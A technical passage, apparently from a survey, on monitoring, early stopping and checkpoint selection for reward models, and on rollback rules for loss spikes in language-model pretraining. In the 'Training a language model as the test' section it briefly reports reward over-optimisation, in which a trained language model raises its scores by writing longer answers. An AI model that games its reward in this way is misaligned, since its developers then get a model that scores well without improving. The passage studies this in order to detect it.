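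The last column matters for anyone who selects a checkpoint using held-out pairs from a dataset. Among the trained models, the one that did best on dataset answers was the worst at judging the language model's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this were poor at training language models and tended to cause over-optimisation. Including some of the language model's answers in the held-out set would reveal the problem, but someone has to label them.

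Variance alone is no better as a target. In a second experiment with public reward models, one with 2 billion weights had the highest variance for every language model tested. The language models learned to score well on it, but it was inaccurate, so their true reward did not rise to match. Variance also depends on which language model writes the answers, so a value measured for one may not hold for another. Within a single reward-model run, the developer can manage this by sampling answers from the intended language model once and scoring the same answers at every checkpoint.

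### What a public benchmark predicts

A benchmark provides labels that the developer did not have to collect. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Evaluating a model with 8 billion weights takes about 8 minutes, so it is practical to test every checkpoint.

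Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-n sampling, across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers per prompt. A second experiment used 17 reward models to train a language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and averaged its results over nine tasks. The language model averaged 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
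|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with matching base model and prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three trained on deliberately reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on a different base model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two trained on a different set of prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark identified the reward models with reversed labels. Among the nine sound and well-matched ones, a 19-point difference in score had almost no effect on the results of PPO. The three highest scorers barely improved the language model, apparently because they came from a different model family. This last problem affects the choice between published reward models more than the choice between checkpoints, since all the checkpoints of one run share a base model and training prompts. For choosing checkpoints, it matters more that large score differences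 between sound reward models had so little effect.

Two of the nine reward models differed only in how long they were trained. At a learning rate of 0.00002, one epoch gave a benchmark score of 55.6 and three epochs gave 49.8. The best-of-16 result fell from 51.5 to 48.0, but the PPO result fell only from 60.7 to 60.2. That half point could easily be noise, because two other reward models with identical listed settings had PPO results 0.8 apart. Overtraining therefore clearly damaged the reward model on the first two measures but had no visible effect on the PPO result. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run, which would hide any damage that appeared later in the run.

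Results on their benchmark also show that the common advice to train for one epoch does not always hold. At a learning rate of 0.000003, with the rest of the setup unchanged, the score rose from 60.0 after one epoch to 63.5 after two, then fell to 61.9 after three. At 0.00002, it fell with every additional epoch. Eight of the eighteen best models in their comparison of base models and datasets had trained for two epochs. Monitoring a held-out measure can reveal such differences, which a fixed epoch count would miss.

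Other studies mostly agree that accuracy on a general benchmark is a weak guide to the results of reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and downstream results among top models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained language models with 17 reward models and found that accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in their performance, while accuracy on the study's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also claims a closer link to downstream quality than other benchmarks have. In both cases the developers of the winning benchmark ran the comparison, and Malik and colleagues point out that such correlations depend on the chosen downstream tasks.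 Someone training a reward model can at least conclude that the benchmark should resemble the intended use.

*R-Align* (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of giving a score. The models' accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.37 with the results of training, but the accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow weakens almost any correlation. A measure that also checked the reasoning behind each verdict had a correlation of 0.95. Bradley-Terry reward models give no reasoning, so this measure can't be used on them.

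*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Razin and colleagues' work, explains part of the mismatch. Reinforcement learning generally makes an answer less likely if its score is below the average for the language model's current answers, so putting two below-average answers in the wrong order can have little effect. Errors on answers that the language model almost never writes also matter little. Some errors even help. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a more common one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. With these correct rewards, the model stayed on the common answer for a long time during training. When that answer was wrongly given −1, the model moved directly to the best one.

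Shang and colleagues turned this into a modified accuracy, which does not penalize a ranking error if the rejected answers score below the language model's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models. The modified measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The "true" reward came from another reward model, as in most of these experiments.

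### Training a language model as the test

The most direct test of a checkpoint is to train a language model with it as the reward model and judge the answers. This is also the slowest test, because it requires a second training run.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran this test on checkpoints from a single run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their 4-billion-parameter reward model compared two stories, wrote out its reasoning and named the better one. They saved it every 50 steps and used the checkpoints to train language models. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% at step 250 and 82.3% at step 300. But the checkpoint from step 250 produced a better language model than the one from step 300, so keeping the most accurate checkpoint would have been the wrong choice.

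This is close to the decision a reward model developer faces, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one creative writing experiment, with a generative model trained by reinforcement learning rather than with the Bradley-Terry loss. The final judge of quality was another trained model. When Raychev and colleagues checked one of their other findings with a second judge, the result was inconclusive.

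The experiments also show that which reward model looks better can depend on when the language model's training stops. A language model trained with a fine-tuned reward model peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. Another, trained with the same reward model before fine-tuning, had reached 542 by that step. The fine-tuned reward model was better by peak rating but worse by final rating, so a fair test of two reward model checkpoints compares whole training curves.

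The judge can miss problems too. In one of the highly rated runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes a related warning sign, growing answer length. The language model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The developers concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to this kind of exploitation mattered more for the final result than its RewardBench score.

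Best-of-n sampling is a partial test that takes less compute because it doesn't need a training run for every checkpoint. The developer generates and grades 16 answers per prompt once, then has each checkpoint choose among them. This tests the reward model on answers from the right language model, but not on the answers that model writes after training has made them unlike those in the fixed set.

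### When validation loss improves and control collapses

A study outside language modelling shows how misleading a validation loss can be. A world model is a network that learns to predict how an environment responds to actions. A planner can then try actions inside the model and carry out those with the highest predicted reward. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained such models on 872 human attempts at LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and tested checkpoints by having the planner fly the spacecraft.

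In one run, the average return peaked around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while validation loss kept improving. Five of eight runs with different random seeds collapsed. With the same seed, one configuration collapsed on one type of GPU but not on another.

Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for a warning sign that needed no test flights. They computed 108 summaries of the models' behaviour on recorded data across 17 runs, and none predicted the collapse better than chance after correcting for the number tried. The most promising had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome, but on twelve new runs its correlations were close to zero. An earlier version of the paper claimed, based on a single run, that a measure they had devised could select good checkpoints. They withdrew the claim after testing more runs.

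Developers measure both reward models and world models on recorded data, then hand them to an optimiser that searches for high predicted reward, so they should not treat falling held-out loss as proof that a reward model is safe to optimise against. The world models' failure rate does not carry over to reward models, because a landing takes hundreds of steps and each action changes the situation in which the planner chooses the next, whereas a reward model usually scores a finished answer once. The comparison with over-optimisation is also uncertain, because the plans in the collapsing runs did not move measurably farther from the training data than those in healthy runs, at least before touchdown. On a second control task, none of the eight runs collapsed. As with world models, developers should test a promising monitored quantity on several new runs before relying on it.

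### Matching quantities to failures

Among the quantities that take little compute to measure, the rescaled held-out loss has the best evidence for choosing a checkpoint when overfitting is the main concern, although that evidence comes from ordinary classifiers. The other quantities are more useful as separate alarms for failures that this loss does not detect.

| Quantity | Failure it can guard against | When it responds | What it misses |
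|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Spikes and divergence | Within a few updates | Overfitting, especially after the first pass |
| Gradient norm | Instability, as confirmation of a high loss | At about the same time as the spike | Overfitting and poor ranking |
| Held-out Bradley-Terry loss | Overfitting and lasting divergence | At the next check | Whether ranking or confidence is at fault; score offset |
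| Held-out accuracy | Loss of ranking ability | At the next check, often later than the loss | Overconfidence and gaps that are too small |
| Held-out loss after rescaling | Loss of ranking ability, including misplaced confidence between pairs | At the next check | Uniform overconfidence; a few inflated scores |
| Calibration error | Uniform overconfidence, which rescaling can repair | At the next check | Poor ranking |
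| Largest absolute score | Rounding errors caused by a large offset | At the next check, without labels | Everything about quality |
| Spread on the language model's answers | Slow learning caused by scores that are too close together | At the next check, without labels | Wrong rankings |
| Public benchmark | Gross errors such as reversed labels; poor best-of-n selection | Minutes after saving a checkpoint | Small differences that matter in reinforcement learning; mismatch with the language model |
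| Quality of a language model trained on the reward | Over-optimisation and poor teaching | After a further training run | Flaws that the final judge shares or does not look for |

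## Rules that decide when to stop and which checkpoint to keep

A developer who has chosen a quantity to monitor still has to decide when the run ends and which saved weights to keep. The rules below differ in how they make these two decisions. To compare them, take a hypothetical run planned for two epochs, with four checks of the held-out loss in each:

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
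|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 0.640 | 0.612 | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.596 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.619 |

The loss is lowest at check 5, but it rises once before that, at check 4.

### A fixed budget

The simplest rule, and the usual one for reward models, is to train for one epoch and keep the final weights. Here it ends the run at check 4 with a loss of 0.601, close to the best value. It needs no held-out set, so every comparison can go into training. But it stops after one epoch even when a second would help, as a second did at one of the learning rates Malik and colleagues tried.

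*Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) also uses no held-out data, but it adapts the length of the run, using a stopping criterion computed from gradient statistics. Its experiments include logistic regression, which is what training a reward model amounts to when its features are fixed.

### Patience

A patience rule has two settings, the patience p and a minimum improvement δ:

1. Set the best loss to infinity and the counter to 0.
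2. At each check, measure the held-out loss.
3. If it is below the best loss by more than δ, save the checkpoint, record the new best loss and reset the counter to 0.
4. Otherwise, add 1 to the counter. If the counter reaches p, stop and return the saved checkpoint.

With δ at zero, a patience of 1 stops the example run at check 4 and keeps the checkpoint from check 3. With a patience of 3, training continues past the small rise, reaches the lower loss at check 5, and stops at check 8. An early-stopping package documented on JuliaHub has a default patience of 6, which would let this run continue to check 11 if the developer had planned a run that long.

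The minimum improvement, δ, prevents tiny gains from prolonging the run. With δ at 0.005 and a patience of 3, the gain of 0.002 at check 5 doesn't count, so the run stops at check 6 and returns the checkpoint from check 3. A variation saves the checkpoint at every new low but resets the counter only for gains above δ. It also stops at check 6 but returns the checkpoint from check 5.

A reasonable δ is about the size of the sampling error. Suppose the held-out set has 2,000 pairs, and the change in loss between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs. The average change then has a standard error of 0.1/√2000, or about 0.0022. The gain from check 3 to check 5 is smaller than that, so it could easily be sampling error.

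### Generalisation loss, progress and successive increases

*Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) defined three families of stopping criteria. All of them return the weights with the lowest held-out loss so far, so they differ only in when they end the run.

Let E(t) be the held-out loss at time t and E_opt(t) the lowest held-out loss up to then. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current value exceeds the lowest:

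GL(t) = 100 · (E(t) / E_opt(t) − 1).

The criterion GL_α stops the run when GL(t) exceeds a threshold α. In the example, GL is 0.5 at check 4, returns to 0 at check 5, then climbs to 1.3, 2.5 and 3.9 at checks 6, 7 and 8. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 3 therefore stop the run at checks 6, 7 and 8, respectively.

A threshold of 5 would not stop it and is probably too lax for a reward model, because 5% of 0.596 is 0.030, almost a third of the total fall from 0.693 to 0.596. A loss of 0.693 is what the model gets when it scores both responses in every pair equally.

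The progress quotient tolerates a higher generalisation loss while the training loss is still falling quickly, on the assumption that the model may yet recover. Progress is measured over a strip of k successive readings of the training loss:

P_k(t) = 1000 · (average training loss in the strip / lowest training loss in the strip − 1).

The criterion PQ_α stops the run when GL(t)/P_k(t) exceeds α. Suppose the average training loss in each strip is 0.6% above the strip's lowest loss up to check 7, but only 0.3% above it at check 8. Progress, P_k(t), is then 6 at check 7 and 3 at check 8, and the quotient rises from 0.42 to 1.29. With α = 0.75, the run stops at check 8.

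Prechelt computed progress, P, from the average error over the whole training set. Raw minibatch losses would be too noisy for this criterion. With minibatches of 64 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.5 per pair, the lowest of five readings is typically about 0.07 below their average by chance. At a training loss of 0.52, that makes P about 160, and the quotient at check 8 would be only 0.02. Even if each reading were averaged over 50 minibatches, noise would keep P at about 20, and a threshold of 0.75 would still not stop this run.

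The third family, UP_s, stops the run when the held-out loss has risen s times in a row, however small the rises. It resembles patience, but it compares each value with the previous one rather than with the best so far. If the loss at check 7 had been 0.603 instead of 0.611, a patience of 3 would still have stopped the run at check 8, whereas UP₃ would have restarted its count.

| Rule | Run ends at check | Checkpoint kept | Its held-out loss |
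|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 4 | 4 | 0.601 |
| Patience 1, or UP₁ with the best weights kept | 4 | 3 | 0.598 |
| Patience 3, minimum improvement 0.005 | 6 | 3 | 0.598 |
| GL₁ | 6 | 5 | 0.596 |
| Patience 2, GL₂ or UP₂ | 7 | 5 | 0.596 |
| Patience 3, GL₃, UP₃ or PQ₀.₇₅ | 8 | 5 | 0.596 |
| Full training, then selection | 8 | 5 | 0.596 |

### What slower rules gain

Real curves can be much rougher than this example. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows one with 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at around epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, took about seven times as long and lowered the validation error by 1.1%.

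To measure this trade-off more broadly, Prechelt trained small networks in 1,296 runs across 12 problems and recorded where each of 14 criteria would have stopped each run. The table shows six of the criteria, with training time and test error relative to GL₂. The last column gives the share of runs in which the criterion matched the lowest validation error found by any of the 14.

| Criterion | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
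|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL₂ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| PQ₁ | 1.80 | 0.994 | 70% |
| PQ₃ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP₈ | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

The slowest criterion gave a test error about 4% lower than the fastest and took about four times as long. Much of the extra time was wasted, since PQ₃ trained on average about three times as long as it took to reach the weights it kept. Prechelt therefore recommends a fast criterion unless small improvements are worth a lot of computation. For developers who train several networks and pick the best, he recommends GL, which finds a good result more often for the time it takes.

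These networks started from random weights and trained for up to 3,000 epochs on at most a few thousand examples. A reward model starts from a trained language model and may train on its data once or twice, so the fourfold increase in training time is unlikely to apply. In a run of 500 updates, the slowest possible rule is to complete them all, which is often practical.

### Selecting after full training

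Finishing the planned run and then choosing the best checkpoint removes the risk of stopping too soon. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with patience on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. They trained classifiers with three losses (cross-entropy, C-Loss and PolyLoss). For each run, they chose checkpoints by each of these losses on validation data, or directly by the target metric. The target metric was accuracy, macro-F1 (which gives every class equal importance) or the Matthews correlation coefficient (which uses all the types of error).

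They trained every model for the full planned length, up to 20,000 epochs on the tabular data, and worked out afterwards where a patience of 20 epochs would have stopped it. Both approaches were therefore tested on the same runs. The measure of failure was the relative gap

(best test result in the full run − test result of the chosen checkpoint) / best test result in the full run.

The table gives the 95th percentile of this gap, which only one run in twenty exceeded. The figures are for models trained with cross-entropy, the closest of the three losses to the Bradley-Terry loss.

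| Target metric and data | Full training, chosen by cross-entropy | Full training, chosen by target metric | Patience, using cross-entropy | Patience, using target metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, tabular | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1, tabular | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Matthews correlation, tabular | 16.5% | 10.7% | 18.5% | 32.4% |
| Accuracy, images | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |

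On the tabular data, the target metric was better than cross-entropy for choosing among all the checkpoints of a finished run, but worse when it also decided when to stop. On images, it was far better in both roles, though not for every training loss. When image models trained with C-Loss were stopped on macro-F1, the gap rose from 3.7% to 97.2%, so some runs must have ended when the model had learned almost nothing.

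The comparison puts early stopping at a disadvantage. A patience of 20 epochs is a thousandth of a 20,000-epoch run, while a patience of 3 checks is more than a third of a run with eight. The gap also doesn't account for the computation that stopping saves. Apicella and colleagues tested no transformers or language tasks, so their most relevant result for reward models is the qualitative finding that a measure can be good for ranking checkpoints but bad for deciding when to end the run.

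### Why accuracy can end a run too soon

A likely reason is that accuracy changes only when the model reverses its ranking of a pair. If the preferred answer goes from 0.5 points behind to 0.1 points behind, the loss on that pair falls from 0.974 to 0.744, but accuracy stays the same. With 200 held-out pairs, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point. A model that gains 0.1 percentage points of accuracy per check needs about five checks to show one step, so a patience of 3 can stop training while the model is still improving.

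Noise makes this worse. If the model ranks a few pairs correctly by chance at one check, accuracy reaches a high that later, better checkpoints may not beat for some time. These plateaus matter less when the checkpoint is selected after full training, because the later checkpoints still exist.

The results of Apicella and colleagues are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. Their patience rule counts a tie as a failure to improve, and they say that monitoring the target metric may end training prematurely. But they do not attribute this to the metric's coarseness, and their gap combines the harm from stopping early with the harm from choosing a poor checkpoint from those already seen. Their smallest datasets had only about 135 validation examples, so one example changed accuracy by 0.7 points. This coarseness might explain why stopping on accuracy worked better on the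 larger image datasets, but the networks also differed, and the researchers did not vary validation set size separately.

A developer can avoid the problem by using one metric to decide when to stop and another to choose the checkpoint, which Apicella and colleagues leave to future work. For a reward model, the rescaled held-out loss is a natural candidate for deciding when to stop, because it is finer-grained than accuracy and is unaffected by uniform overconfidence.

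### Reward models that keep receiving new labels

In preference-based reinforcement learning for games and simulated robots, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour while the agent is still learning. The reward model's dataset keeps growing as they do, so there may be no single point at which to stop training it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, controlled overfitting in this setting by adjusting a penalty on large weights instead of the training time. They held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, for each of several reward models and kept the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In outline, the rule is:

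1. Divide the validation loss by the training loss.
2. If the ratio is above 1.5, strengthen the penalty.
3. If it is below 1.1, weaken the penalty.

In the earlier example of a model that ranks every training pair correctly but only 72% of held-out pairs, a score gap of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.3, inside the band. The held-out loss is lowest at a gap of 0.94, but the ratio there is 1.8, above the band. The rule would hold the gap to about 0.71, where the held-out loss is 0.599, compared with the minimum of 0.593. Keeping the ratio in the band therefore doesn't produce the best model, but in this case it comes close and prevents the much larger held-out losses at wide gaps. The rule never ends training or chooses a checkpoint, so it is an alternative to early stopping.

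In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained reward models in repeated rounds. In one setting on simulated walking tasks, a teacher labelled 140 new pairs of clips every 20,000 steps, up to a total of 1,400. After each round, the program updated the reward models on minibatches drawn from all the labels so far. Labels from the first round were available in all ten rounds, so the models had many chances to memorise them.

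In each round of updates, the published algorithm runs a loop of gradient steps. It doesn't specify the number of steps or a training accuracy at which to end the round. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such methods, describes the same loop and also gives no accuracy threshold.

A threshold of this kind is easy to implement, but whether it is safe depends on the labels. *PEBBLE*'s main experiments used a scripted teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so a model could reach 95% training accuracy without learning any wrong labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that ranks every pair correctly agrees with only 75% of them. To reach 95%, it would also have to fit four-fifths of the wrong labels. With human labels, a model therefore has to overfit to reach a threshold above the rate at which annotators agree.

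One of the simulated teachers in *B-Pref* gave wrong labels 10% of the time, and both methods tested often performed poorly with teachers that made such mistakes. *B-Pref* did not test whether shorter rounds of reward-model training would have helped.

### When the learning rate decays

Every rule that keeps an earlier checkpoint treats it as the model that a shorter run would have produced, which is correct if the learning rate is constant, as in the tabular experiments of Apicella and colleagues. Many runs instead lower the learning rate towards zero, so an early checkpoint misses the low-rate phase that a shorter run would have included.

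Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from η₀ to zero over 3,000 updates, but training stops at update 1,500. The rate is then still η₀/2, and the learning rates so far add up to 1,125η₀. In a run planned for 1,500 updates, the rate would have reached zero by then, and the total would be only 750η₀. The stopped model has therefore trained at a higher average learning rate than the planned one, but it has missed the final phase, in which the rate falls to zero.

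That phase lowers the loss because smaller steps reduce the wandering caused by minibatch noise. In the earlier example with 75-to-25 labels, wandering adds only about 0.0008 to the average loss at a step size of 1, but a hundred independent directions with the same noise would together add 0.08. At a step size of 0.1, they would add less than 0.01. The difference is larger than the fall in held-out loss between checks 1 and 5 of the example run.

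A patience rule can end a run shortly before the falling learning rate would have improved the model. When the checkpoint is chosen after full training, a late one may score best because of its low learning rate, even though a shorter run with its own complete decay would have been better. The decay also limits overfitting, since with linear decay to zero the last 10% of updates account for only 1% of the summed learning rate. A flat held-out loss in that phase may only mean that the weights have almost stopped changing.

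One way around this is to keep the learning rate constant while monitoring the run, return to the best checkpoint, and train briefly from there while lowering the rate to zero. The extra updates can also overfit, so the developer should check the held-out loss again at the end. Alternatively, the developer can use the monitored run only to choose a training length, then train a new model with a schedule that ends there. Prechelt suggests retraining from scratch for a different reason, so that the validation examples can be added to the training set. For a reward model it is safer to keep those examples out of training so the developer can use them to check whether the new schedule worked.

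Developers can also train separate models for 1, 1.5 and 2 epochs, each with a complete schedule, and compare their final checkpoints. This takes 4.5 epochs of training instead of 2, but it compares models that a developer would actually use.

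## How a rollback rule works, and its record in large training runs

A rollback rule returns a training run to an earlier checkpoint and continues from there, whereas early stopping and checkpoint selection end by choosing which weights to keep. Nearly all published experience with rollback comes from language-model pretraining, where a run can last more than a million updates and starting over would waste an enormous amount of computation.

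### The rule, step by step

A rollback rule needs a checkpoint interval I, a trigger, a change to make before each retry, and a maximum number of retries R.

1. Save the full training state every I updates, and keep several of these checkpoints.
2. Measure the monitored quantity at every update or at regular checks.
3. If the trigger fires, stop and load a checkpoint from before the failure.
4. Change something, such as the data order or the learning rate.
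5. Resume training. If the run gets safely past the point of failure, set the retry count back to 0.
6. If the trigger fires again near the same point, add 1 to the retry count, then go back further or make a larger change.
7. After R retries, give up and leave the decision to a person.

For the third step, *K2-V2* gives a formula:

t_rollback = ⌊t_spike / I⌋ × I,

where t_spike is the update at which the monitor detects the spike and the brackets mean rounding down. With checkpoints every 250 updates, a spike at update 199,555 sends the run back to update 199,500. A spike at update 199,745 would send it to the same place. The rule therefore goes back anywhere from 0 to 249 updates, depending only on when the last save happened. It also assumes that the last checkpoint is healthy, which is not always true.

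### What the program has to restore

A program that resumes a run needs the weights, the optimiser's running averages, and the run's position in the learning-rate schedule and the training data. To continue exactly as before, it must also restore the state of the random number generators on every processor and the settings for mixed-precision arithmetic, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

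*SOLAR* (2026), a system that adjusts learning rates during pretraining, restores all of these. To test the procedure, its developers forced a spike by multiplying the learning rate by eight, then rolled back. The restored run used the same training examples as an undisturbed one and matched its path to within 0.0000003. The system keeps two checkpoints, taken 1,000 updates apart, and maintaining them added 0.59% to the training time of a model with a billion weights.

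Storage can be a bigger burden than time. If a program stores each trainable weight and its two AdamW averages as 32-bit numbers, a reward model with 8 billion weights, all of them trained, needs about 96 gigabytes per checkpoint. A reward model with a million trainable weights on a frozen language model needs about 12 megabytes per checkpoint, so the program can keep every checkpoint of the run.

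If a rollback restores everything exactly, the program will repeat the update that failed. *SOLAR* avoids this by not rolling back the controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that sets its learning rates. A failure triggers an extra update to this controller, so the run resumes with its old weights but a changed controller.

### What to change before retrying

The right change depends on the cause of the failure, which the developer often doesn't know.

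| Change | When it may help | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | The failure came from a one-off event, such as a hardware fault | Otherwise the spike is likely to return |
| Skip the data around the spike | Particular examples set off the failure | The run loses data, and the underlying instability may remain |
| Postpone that data | The examples did harm only in combination with the optimiser's state at the time | Faulty examples come back later |
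| Lower the learning rate | The effective step was too long for the curvature | Training is slower from then on |
| Reset the optimiser's averages | The averages no longer reflect the size of current gradients | The first steps after the reset can be too large |
| Go further back | The checkpoint already contains the fault | The run repeats more work |
| Change the optimiser settings, the architecture or the numerical precision | The fault lies in the design of the run | The developer may have to start again |

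Resetting the averages needs care. Adam corrects them for having started at zero, so the first update after a reset moves every weight by about the full learning rate, however small its gradient. *K2-Horizon* discarded the optimiser state between two phases of pretraining, then raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 updates. A reward model that trains for only 500 updates would need a much shorter warm-up.

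*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a way to handle loss spikes without a checkpoint, which was used to train the Ling family of language models. The training program computes the loss before it changes the weights, so it can skip an update when it detects a spike. It returns the skipped data to later batches at random and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. The developers say this reduced the harm from spikes, but they changed several things at once, so the contribution of each is unclear.

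Sometimes only a design change stops the spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes from which training of MIST, a chemistry model, never recovered. The team couldn't trace the spikes to particular data, and changing how the program split molecules into tokens didn't remove them. They stopped after the team moved the normalisation step to before each layer and lowered β₂, the decay rate of Adam's squared-gradient average.

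### Undoing one step at a time

The idea of undoing a bad step is much older than large language models. The bold driver method, from neural-network research in the late 1980s, compares the full training loss before and after each update. If the loss fell, the method keeps the new weights and raises the step size, typically by 5 or 10%. If the loss rose, it restores the old weights and halves the step size. In the earlier four-pair example, a first step of size 8 raises the loss from 0.693 to 1.00. The bold driver would undo that step, try size 4, and keep the result because the loss falls to 0.687.

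A line search does the same testing before it commits to a step. The usual condition for accepting a step size η is

L(w − ηg) ≤ L(w) − cη‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient and c a small constant such as 0.0001.

Non-monotone line searches allow some increases in the loss by replacing L(w) on the right-hand side with the highest of the last few losses. If those were 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, a step from 0.50 to 0.58 would pass. The loss can rise from one step to the next, but the highest value in the window can never increase. This suits full-batch training at the edge of stability better than the strict version does, because the loss sometimes rises there during normal progress.

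All these methods measure the loss on the same data before and after a step. The logged losses in minibatch training come from different batches, so a rollback rule that uses them has to trigger only on extreme rises.

### Measuring how unusual a loss is

*K2-V2* defines a score for this purpose, and *K2-Horizon* uses it too. Let y_t be the training loss at update t and m_t the median of recent losses, taken over a window of 1% of the planned run. MAD_t, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the losses in the window and their own rolling medians. The score is

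z_t = (y_t − m_t) / (1.4826 · MAD_t),

and a value above 5 counts as a spike. The factor 1.4826 puts the score on a familiar scale. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the median distance by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, gives the standard deviation.

For example, the loss in the *K2-Horizon* run jumped to 1.07 for a single update when the median was 0.89. Its score was about 15, meaning that the difference of 0.18 was about 15 times the usual fluctuation. That fluctuation was therefore about 0.18 / 15 = 0.012, and any loss above 0.89 + 5 × 0.012 = 0.95 would have counted as a spike at that stage. Training continued normally after this spike.

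Medians matter because a spike would distort the mean and standard deviation. Suppose a window holds 90 normal readings, with a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, and 10 readings of 3.0 from a spike in progress. The whole window has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.73, so the next reading of 3.0 is only 3 standard deviations above the mean, and a threshold of 5 would miss it. The median barely moves, and the robust score puts the same reading about 34 fluctuations above it.

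The score needs adjusting before it can work on a reward model. A window of 1% of a 500-update run would hold five readings, too few to estimate the usual fluctuation. A fixed window of 50 to 100 readings is more sensible, although the rule then can't cover the first part of the run. The loss threshold also depends strongly on batch size. If the median loss is 0.58 and the loss on single pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 5 corresponds to a loss of about 0.89 with minibatches of 64 pairs, and about 1.46 with minibatches of 8. In small minibatches, one badly misjudged pair can raise the average a lot, so chance will produce high scores more often than it would under a normal distribution.

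### When a spike should trigger a rollback

Both K2 teams used the score to count spikes afterwards, but their live monitors used a simpler test with two conditions. The lowest loss over the last w updates must be above one threshold, to show that the rise is persistent, and the highest must be above a second, to show that it is severe.

*K2-Horizon* describes a program that checked the last 35 minutes of losses every 30 minutes. It rolled the run back if it found ten consecutive updates with every loss above 0.97 and at least one above 1.2. A more sensitive test, with five consecutive losses above 0.95 and one above 0.99, only triggered a notification. The single reading of 1.07 would not have met either test, despite its score of 15.

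A longer spike in the same phase clearly met the stricter test. Starting at update 84,114, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 updates. It was still above normal when the team abandoned that branch at update 84,547. They resumed from update 82,001, and the second attempt passed the same point without a spike. The rollback discarded 2,546 updates, or about 85 billion tokens of training.

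*K2-V2*'s developers rolled back only wide spikes because narrow ones often correct themselves and restarting is expensive. They also found that wide spikes sometimes harmed performance on later tasks. The Ling team found that narrow spikes did little harm, while wide ones could push benchmark results close to random guessing. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a biological model trained for about 36,400 updates, gives more direct evidence on brief spikes. Its developers left them alone, and the loss soon returned to its earlier course. Held-out loss was essentially the same at checkpoints before and after each prominent spike.

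Fixed thresholds work only while the normal loss stays in the same range, and the developers of *K2-Horizon* point out that they need retuning when that range shifts. In the first phase of *K2-Horizon*, the loss averaged 0.88 near the end. The second phase used different data, and its average loss was still 1.01 at update 50,000. The first threshold of 0.97 would then have been below the normal loss, so only the second condition could have prevented false alarms.

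Loss thresholds are easier to set for reward models, because a model that scores both responses in every pair equally has a loss of 0.693 on any dataset. With minibatches of 64 pairs, a model with that average loss would exceed 0.8 by chance about 4% of the time, but almost never ten times in a row. A rule that requires ten consecutive losses above 0.8 and one above 1.2 would therefore rarely interrupt a healthy run. The rule should check the loss at every update, since checking every half hour could miss much of a short run.

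An earlier warning would avoid more lost work, but the gradient norm did not provide one. *K2-Horizon* modelled the chance that a spike would begin at a given update. A one-standard-deviation increase in the log gradient norm over the previous ten updates multiplied the odds by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Increases 11 to 100 updates before the spike had no measurable predictive value. Even a rise in the last ten updates is weak evidence. The final model's own history had about one spike per 2,500 updates in the first phase, so a rise of two standard deviations would increase the chance to only about one in 700. *K2-Horizon* also cautions that the late rise may already be part of the spike.

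### What the K2-Horizon rollbacks achieved

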